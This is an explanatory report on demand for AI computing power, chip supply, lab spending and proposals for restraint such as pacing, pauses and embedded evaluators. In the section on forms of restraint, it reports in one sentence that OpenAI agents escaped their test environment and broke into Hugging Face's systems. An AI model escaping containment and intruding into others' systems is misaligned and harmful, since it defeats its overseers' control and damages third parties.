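# Demand for Computing Power and the Prospects for Restraint Among Frontier AI Labs

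## What compute is and what restraint by AI labs would mean

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from chips built to do many calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Frontier labs are the companies that develop models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The five with the most compute are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok).

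In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic moved to secure far more compute than they had ever used, while leaders at both companies said publicly that AI might be advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. This raises the questions of whether demand for compute will keep rising and whether competing labs will agree to shared safety practices or a slower pace.

### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a very large collection of numbers and a procedure that uses them to turn text into more text. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. In the first and longest stage, chips run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its numbers so that it predicts the text better. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success.

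Inference is the computation that runs a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often pieces of words, and each token a model writes takes another round of arithmetic. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of tokens. A short answer may take a few hundred tokens, while an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself with software tools, can take vastly more.

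Training and inference overlap, because a model that practices tasks during training has to run to do so. Labs also use a lot of compute on experiments that never become products. For these reasons, many published figures split compute into inference for customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training.

### How to count it

The basic unit of compute is the operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Counting total operations suits training runs because they have a beginning and an end. Among the runs for which Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, lists a figure, the largest is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

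A fleet of chips is better measured by how much computing it can do per second. Since chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. They divide each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

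Companies themselves often talk in gigawatts, the electrical power that their data centers can draw. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The technical notes in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) supply what is needed to turn that into chips:

- An H100, with its share of the surrounding servers and network, draws about 1,453 watts.
- The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents.
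- OpenAI probably had about 148 chips of the H100's generation for every 100 of the newer one.

A batch of 148 older and 100 newer chips draws about 424 kilowatts and counts as 148 + 253 = 401 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 945 per megawatt, or about 1.8 million for 1,900 megawatts. Epoch's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, because it also includes some still older chips and accounts for uncertainty about what OpenAI measured. The same power would run only 1.3 million actual H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so growth in gigawatts understates growth in compute.

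Such a fleet would need about two weeks for a run the size of Grok 4's, or longer if much of the run consists of practice on tasks, which uses chips less efficiently. This estimate assumes that an H100 peaks at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and that real runs achieve perhaps a quarter of that peak.

H100-equivalents measure theoretical arithmetic speed, but inference also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

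### Four things people call demand

Arguments about demand for compute go wrong when the two sides mean different quantities. User demand is what customers would use at today's prices if nobody turned them away. Lab demand is what the labs would buy if they could get it, for research as well as for customers. Contracted compute is what the labs have signed contracts for, and installed compute is what is running in a data center now.

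Anthropic's filings show how much user demand, current spending on compute and purchase commitments can differ. In October 2026 it published an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. The filing describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. An amended filing put its purchase commitments and leases, almost all of them for compute, at about $895.4 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

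That last number covers many years, and the contracts behind it differ in how firmly they bind. Either side can leave Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, whereas Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum sums whether or not it uses the chips. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) recounts an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A contracted total is a better guide to a lab's expectations than to the number of chips it will receive.

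Lab demand is the hardest of the four to observe because it consists of purchases that labs wanted to make but couldn't, so the evidence is mostly testimony. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leaders at most major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called chip production a binding constraint on the buildout in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

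The amount of installed compute is uncertain because chips take time to install after they are sold. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running by then at about 16 million if the delay was three months and about 12 million if it was six.

These distinctions matter because usage can fall while demand grows. Suppose that in January a lab's customers want 100 billion tokens a day and its chips can produce exactly that. By July customers want 200 billion at the same price. The lab has added a fifth more chips, enough for 120 billion, but it sets aside a quarter of the fleet to train its next model, so it can serve only 90 billion. User demand has doubled and usage has fallen by 10%, and anyone who looked only at usage would conclude that customers were losing interest.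 The lab might impose usage limits or let its service slow down. It might also raise its price until customers want only 90 billion, and the shortage would then show up as higher revenue instead of a queue.

Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool for training, research and customers, so chips used for one purpose are unavailable for the others. According to Epoch, the hourly price of renting a chip rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026. During a shortage, usage figures mostly measure supply, so prices and waiting times are a better guide to what users want.

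### Who uses the world's AI compute

AI labs do not always own the compute they use. Five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these companies and others. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' compute but share it with advertising systems. Google's cloud business also takes about half of Google's compute and uses some of that half to run Gemini models for business customers.

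In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives figures for each lab at the same date. The table compares them with a world total of 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Approximate share of world total |
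|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the total. On the newer data, "probably less than half" is still right if chips took three months to come online, but narrowly wrong if they took six. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips. The OpenAI figure probably leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including it might raise the figure by up to a quarter. These numbers are also a year old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have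 been growing faster than the rest of the industry.

Nobody has a full breakdown of the remainder. Epoch suggests it may include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely downloadable models, and systems that aren't language models. The algorithms that choose what appears in an Instagram feed, for example, use a large amount of compute.

Despite their many customers, the labs use much of their compute for R&D. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, while R&D had the larger share the year before. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic's S-1 shows a further shift toward R&D. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44% a year earlier, even though revenue had grown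 14-fold. Training, research and the company's own use of its models took at least 66%.

Only a minority of that R&D spending goes into final training runs, which produce the models that labs release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D costs. Final training runs made up about 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, training data generation and models that were never released. Three companies is a small sample, but they differ greatly in size and business. A rule that covered only final runs would leave most of a lab's R&D compute unrestricted.

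### Forms of restraint

In the debate about AI labs, restraint means any choice to develop or release AI more slowly or carefully than competition alone would lead a lab to do. Proposals range from shared documentation to stopping altogether.

Adopting common testing methods is the least demanding form of restraint. Labs run the same tests for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and report the results in the same way. No lab has to act on a bad result, but outsiders can compare labs.

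Outside evaluators do not have to rely on the lab's word. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier lab give a team from an independent group, such as the AI testing organization METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. The team would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both finished models and how they are trained. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed his company to this without waiting for others. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

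Conditions for release are the first form of restraint that can hold a product back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, requires additional safeguards once a model reaches specified levels of capability or risk. Such conditions need not slow research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk made this point when he endorsed pacing, saying that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public while continuing their research. A lab could then keep its best model in-house and use it to build a better one. When each generation of AI systems helps to build a more capable next one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. It is one of the two developments that Amodei says changed his mind about speed.

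A cap limits development itself. It might restrict the number of operations in a training run, the abilities a model may have, or how fast either may increase. Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier development while letting it continue. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

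A conditional pause stops some or all of the work until the lab has met a stated condition, such as repairing a security failure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A halt sets no condition for resuming work. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

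This ordering is only rough. A release condition that no model can satisfy binds harder than a generous cap.

Who holds back matters just as much. A lab that acts alone, as OpenAI did with its pause, needs nobody's permission, but it bears the whole loss if customers move to a rival. Several labs may also hold back at about the same time without promising each other anything. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped for this when he wrote that voluntary slowdowns should become commonplace until labs have shared safety bars. Soon after Amodei's announcement, Altman said that OpenAI would take on embedded evaluators too, a small case of one lab following another. Restraint of this kind is as easy to abandon as it is to start, because a lab that speeds up again has broken no promise.

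Under an agreement, each lab holds back because the others have promised to do the same. This addresses what economists call a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all held back but each has reason not to do so alone. Unlike the looser arrangements, an agreement requires verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping their promises. In the United States it may also require an antitrust waiver, which is government permission for an agreement between competitors that the law might otherwise forbid. The staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed it when Fortune (2026) reported on it in July.

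Demand for compute affects the prospects for restraint through the labs' finances. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has committed to spend on compute, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. A lab that expects demand to keep growing stands to lose a lot of sales by releasing a model six months late. If it expects demand to level off, it stands to lose fewer sales but must still pay for the compute.

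## The case that demand for compute will keep outrunning supply

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. For a shortage to last, demand at current prices has to grow faster than that.

People who expect demand for compute to keep outrunning supply give four reasons. People find more uses for more capable models, agents use far more tokens per task than chat does, and training runs keep growing. The newest reason is that labs now run large numbers of agents in their own research, so they compete with their customers for the same chips.

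### New uses, longer tasks and larger training runs

A chatbot that answers questions competes with free search engines, but an agent that can fix a program competes with hours of a programmer's time, so a company will pay for many more tokens to use the agent. As models improve, more jobs become worth giving to them.

Google regularly reports how many tokens its models process each minute for outside developers and companies, one of the few regular series on usage. Google (2025) put the figure at 7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. It rose to 10 billion and then 16 billion over the next two quarters, according to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives 22 billion for the quarter after that. By the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly 32 billion, about 4.6 times the figure a year earlier, according to a statement quoted in Search Engine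 Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). Google is only one seller, though, and some of the growth may come from customers switching from rivals.

Agents use more tokens mainly because they read so much. A chat question may need only one reply, but an agent fixing a program takes many steps, and at each step the model reads a record of its instructions, the files it has opened and what it has already tried. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The average OpenRouter request has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

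Training also adds to demand, since the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of four to six), according to Epoch AI. Larger data centers make larger training runs possible, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 the record was 300,000.

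Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold forever if the supply of chips grows only 2.5-fold, but final training runs use a small enough share of a lab's compute that this could continue for a few years. Public data don't show that the trend has held since July 2025, when Grok 4, still the largest run with a public estimate, came out. On that trend, somebody should by now have trained a model using nearly ten times as many operations. That may well have happened, since labs seldom publish the figure.

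### Labs as their own customers

OpenAI researchers' use of agents went from negligible to very large within a few months. In late March 2026 the median researcher used $14 worth of tokens a day, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who relied on a chart published by OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the median had passed $600 by mid-August. A November sequel with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day in October, up 62% in a month. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, about double the September figure of $11,000 in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

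These are the list prices a customer would pay for the same tokens, and OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. The list price is still informative during a shortage, because the chips running a researcher's agents could have been serving customers.

The models were also getting better at the work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, though OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Infobae also reports that in October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agents per calendar day, 11 times the level in May.

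This usage is probably still a small part of a frontier lab's compute. If the top tenth of researchers each use at least $23,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $2,400, then every 1,000 researchers use at least $3.2 million a day. Anthropic spent an average of about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026. But the $3.2 million is a minimum, and two more months of growth at 62% a month would multiply it by 2.6.

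The experiments that agents help run may add more to demand for compute than the agents' own tokens. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, although the compute available to its researchers had also grown. The company expects compute to become a more important limit on research as agents remove other bottlenecks. If writing the code for an experiment takes an hour instead of a week, researchers will want to run more experiments than the chips can handle.

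In August, OpenAI introduced a safety restriction that required its Astra model to run only in higher-security environments. The following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training in which models practice tasks) fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. One week at one company is weak evidence, but it fits the claim that labs have a lot of work waiting for chips.

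### How many tokens the world's chips can write

Whether all this causes a lasting shortage depends on how much inference existing chips can do. Epoch AI calculated this in its May study, starting with the hardware.

Epoch imagined running one model, Kimi K2.6, on every GB200 and GB300, the Nvidia chips that together made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a published design. The chips sit in racks of 72 that each work as one machine, and Epoch counted 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the more powerful GB300 racks. In the basic case, each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000 tokens at no less than 35 tokens a second.

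A model answers a request in two stages. First it reads the prompt, processing all the tokens in parallel and storing intermediate results for each one in memory. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the whole model from memory again, along with each user's stored results. Chips can largely do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so Epoch assumed that each stage takes as long as the slower of the two.

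Arithmetic limits how fast a model reads a prompt. With 100 users, a GB200 rack needs about 100 milliseconds for the arithmetic and only about 1 millisecond to move the data. When the model writes its answer, the limit is data movement. The model occupies 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so one fetch takes about 0.87 milliseconds and the thousand fetches for a full answer take 868. But each fetch serves every user on the rack, and each extra user adds only about half a millisecond over the whole answer.

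It is therefore more efficient to serve many users on each rack. Providers can also use the idle arithmetic capacity during writing to start reading the next batch of prompts. With B users, the arithmetic for both stages takes 1.5 × B milliseconds, while moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. These are equal at 869 users, and adding more only makes everybody wait longer. With 869 users, the rack writes 869,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or about 667,000 a second. Epoch's fuller calculation gives a little over 600,000. It includes a common technique in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in one pass.

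Real racks produce less than this, so Epoch adjusted its calculation to fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design. The runs come from InferenceX, a public set of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate to about 400,000 output tokens per second per GB200 rack. The uncorrected calculation had overestimated the output of the measured runs by a factor of five on average, though by less for the runs with the highest output. The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because none of the measured systems came close to the output of a full rack.

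At that rate the 27,000 GB200 racks would write about 11 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion. Longer prompts reduce it steeply:

| Prompt length (tokens) | World output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40, because the model relates each token to the ones before it, and this part of the computation roughly quadruples when the prompt doubles. A shift from chat to agents could therefore use up capacity that looks ample. The figure for the longest prompts may be too pessimistic, though, because Epoch treated every request as new, whereas an agent can often reuse stored results from its previous step.

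### When demand would overtake supply

Epoch projected that inference capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as the arithmetic speed of the world's chips. Their memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but the slower-growing of the two limits capacity in the long run.

Nobody measures demand directly, so Epoch used proxies. Google had said it was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated about 5 billion for all providers. Both figures had been growing around tenfold a year.

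Epoch also estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it as much as engineers at two large companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch converted to about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly allowed some engineers to spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, all 14 million engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

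Suppose supply starts at 20 billion tokens a second and grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, while demand starts at 4 billion and grows by a factor of 10. After a year, supply is 68 billion and demand is 40 billion. After a year and a half, both are about 125 billion. Counting from the end of 2025, demand therefore catches up in the middle of 2027. In general, the time it takes to catch up is the logarithm of the starting ratio of supply to demand, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of demand's growth factor to supply's. Here that is ln(5) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4), or 1.5 years. With 128,000-token prompts, the starting demand of 4 billion would already be eight times what the chips could supply.

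Epoch calls its demand proxies imperfect, and each has a problem that could move the date a lot:

- The size of the models behind the traffic is unknown. If small models account for most of the growth in tokens, demand for chips is growing much more slowly than tenfold. On the other hand, Epoch guesses from prices that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, a leading model when it did the study, so the same chips would write fewer tokens with a model of that size.
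- The traffic figures mix input with output. Epoch converted Google's 1.2 billion to about 130 million output tokens a second by assuming eight tokens of input for each token of output. It seems to have compared the worldwide 5 billion with capacity unconverted. The same conversion would bring it down to about 560 million, leaving supply about 36 times as large as demand and putting the crossing more than three years away.
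- The software-engineer estimate extrapolates from unusually heavy users. The $300 at Apple was also a ceiling on what some engineers could spend, so the top of the range describes a world in which 14 million people use their full allowance every day.

The calculation also excludes the other 60% of the world's compute and doesn't subtract the large share of chips that labs reserve for research.

Newer figures make the growth rates look less lopsided. Google's developer traffic grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half the rate in the May study. Supply, as noted earlier, grew 2.6-fold in 8-bit compute and 4.6-fold in capacity for running agents. Starting from the same fivefold surplus, the gap closes after:

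| Annual growth in supply | Demand grows 10-fold a year | Demand grows 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 3.4-fold | 1.5 years | 5.3 years |
| 4.6-fold | 2.1 years | never |

The bottom right cell is a serious problem for the view, because it pairs the most recent usage series with the most relevant measure of supply. Defenders of the view can reply that usage understates demand during a shortage. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company was working to add capacity to keep up and that its new Gemini 4 Argon model was in heavy use despite limited capacity, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. The 4.6-fold growth in usage is therefore more likely to understate the growth in demand at Google than to overstate it, but nobody can say by how much. Tenfold growth in demand for large models now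 looks like the high end of what the evidence supports.

Epoch expected a compute crunch to raise the price of the largest models while everyday users moved to smaller ones. Efficiency gains would soften the effect by letting small models do what only large ones could do before, but they also make new uses affordable.

### What the largest buyers are spending

The companies that buy most of the chips are spending as though demand will keep growing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates from company results that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Three of them have raised their spending plans for the year substantially since January, and Microsoft's plan is well above Fitzgerald's January estimate.

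| Company | Spending, Q3 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

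Not all of this spending buys AI chips. Amazon's total includes its retail business, and 35% of Google's technical spending in the quarter went to data centers rather than servers and networks. Some of the spending also reflects higher prices. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that Meta raised its spending plan in April partly because component prices were rising. Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026) adds that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company had underestimated how much computing power it would need.

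Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Wall Street forecasts that the four companies' combined spending could top $1 trillion that year, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks this is likely unless the industry agrees to serious pacing.

Even a trillion dollars of spending in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026, might not keep supply growing at its recent rate. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, a common assumption, the capacity added in 2027 would be about 1.9 times that added in 2026, compared with the 2.5-fold growth of recent years. This estimate is rough because chips start running some time after companies pay for them and these four companies are not the only buyers. But it means the shortage could persist even if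 demand grew more slowly than it has so far.

The companies would struggle to raise spending much faster because they are running short of spare cash. By Fitzgerald's count, the four had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Google spent $9.1 billion more in the quarter than its operations brought in. It raised $28.7 billion by issuing debt and $12.4 billion by selling new shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

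### How the AI 2027 compute forecast has fared

Forecasts of rapid growth in compute now have a track record. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is one of the most detailed. It was written in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | What happened |
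|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| AI data center power, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | Over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone |
| Leading lab's compute, around the end of 2025 | About 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading lab's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $33 billion in nine months (Anthropic) |
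| Largest training run completed by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ is the largest with a public estimate |

Dean forecast hardware well. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch's first count in January, which was a little under the forecast. Epoch's later estimate of chips sold is a little over it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that its figure of 10 gigawatts leaves out servers and cooling, and allowing for these, the power figures also roughly agree. Dean also expected advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory to limit production, with plenty of the silicon wafers that processors are made from. Epoch AI later found that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks in 2025.

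Dean forecast 40 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026, but 2.6-fold growth from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would give about 52 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, as much as Dean estimated the whole world produced in 2023. Spending is also ahead of Dean's forecast, which had it reaching $1 trillion a year in 2027. Epoch AI described it in May 2026 as already approaching that level.

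Dean was less accurate about how labs would use the chips. He assumed that training runs would take 40% of a leading lab's compute in 2025 and 2026. Denain and Wu found a far smaller share for OpenAI's final runs, although his category is broader than theirs. He also assumed that serving customers would take 30% of the total in 2025, when OpenAI's actual share was about half. His figure for 2026 was 28%, close to the 27% or less that Anthropic reported for the first half of the year.

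### Shortages despite the buildout

Supply has grown at least as fast as an aggressive 2025 forecast, yet the largest sellers still report that they cannot meet demand. In July 2025 Microsoft expected its shortage to ease during the fiscal year ending in June 2026, but three months later it withdrew that prediction (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). In October 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

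Labs have also rationed compute. Epoch noted in May that Anthropic had cut usage limits at peak hours and given customers incentives to work at other times. Chip rental prices were rising around the same time.

Cloud sales support the companies' claims that demand exceeds supply, though companies asking investors to pay for data centers have a reason to make such claims. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Some of Microsoft's shortage exists because other companies are late delivering capacity, which is also why Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion. That part of the shortage should ease when the capacity arrives, though Microsoft has been wrong about the timing before.

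## The case that demand will slow, and what falling prices do to it

A few weeks after Microsoft told analysts that demand still exceeded its supply, the market for rented chips weakened. At an in-person event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relayed a report by The Information. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks.

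People who expect demand to slow disagree about the cause. Some doubt that AI revenue will ever cover the spending. Others expect customers to move to cheaper models. Some think that token counts exaggerate AI's value and that organizations will be slow to adopt it. Still others think money or electricity will run out first, whatever users want.

### Revenue and spending

Hubert Horan argues in American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) that the money going into data centers may be a massive misallocation of capital. Fortune (2026) puts the spending at roughly 2% of GDP a year and describes it as premised on near-infinite demand for compute.

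The four biggest buyers' planned spending for 2026 adds about $120 billion to their yearly costs if it is spread evenly over six years, a common assumption about how long chips last. That excludes electricity and anything they buy in 2027. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, and Anthropic took in $33 billion in nine months. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap, because some of the spending is unrelated to AI, buildings last longer than six years, and the four companies also earn money from AI in their own products. But the spending makes little sense unless the labs' revenue keeps growing fast.

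OpenAI looks more exposed than Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter at about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's. At the start of December it was still struggling to close a funding round whose target it had cut from $30 billion to $20 billion. It had also put off its stock market listing until the first half of 2027.

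Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence against this argument. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent at most about $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers. It could make a profit quickly by cutting research, though it would risk losing those customers to a rival with a better model.

That revenue could also shrink quickly. About 80% of it came from metered use, so customers can cut their bills without canceling anything. Much of the evidence on their spending comes from Ramp, a corporate card company with data on tens of thousands of American businesses. According to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), 1% of firms account for 80% of business spending on tokens. If those firms cut their spending by a quarter, the rest would have to double their combined spending to make up for it.

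### Cheaper models and cheap tokens

Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, thinks models are already good enough for much of what businesses want. In a November interview he suggested that accounting might need only a model with an IQ of 120, in which case a model with an IQ of 150 would add little. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, looked for signs of this in about six weeks of data from OpenRouter. Roughly 80% of tokens went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more. Customers can save money by switching, since Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

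Token shares understate the importance of expensive models. The 3.3% of tokens sold at $5 per million would bring in as much money as 33% sold at 50 cents per million. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models, and larger companies behave differently. YipitData's *AI & Software* (2026) found in the spring that companies buying through the big cloud providers still strongly preferred premium models.

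Prices at the top of the market suggest that existing models are not good enough for everybody. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years, but finds no clear decline for flagship models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5 (Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*). Few customers would pay that if existing models already met their needs.

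Some people expect small models to run on phones and laptops, which would take work out of data centers. Deloitte predicted that this would not happen on a large scale in 2026, because the AI chips in personal devices can handle only simple requests such as summarizing an email. It cited an estimate that reasoning at length before answering uses more than 100 times as much compute as answering a simple request. Deloitte acknowledged that a later breakthrough might let good models run on cheap chips.

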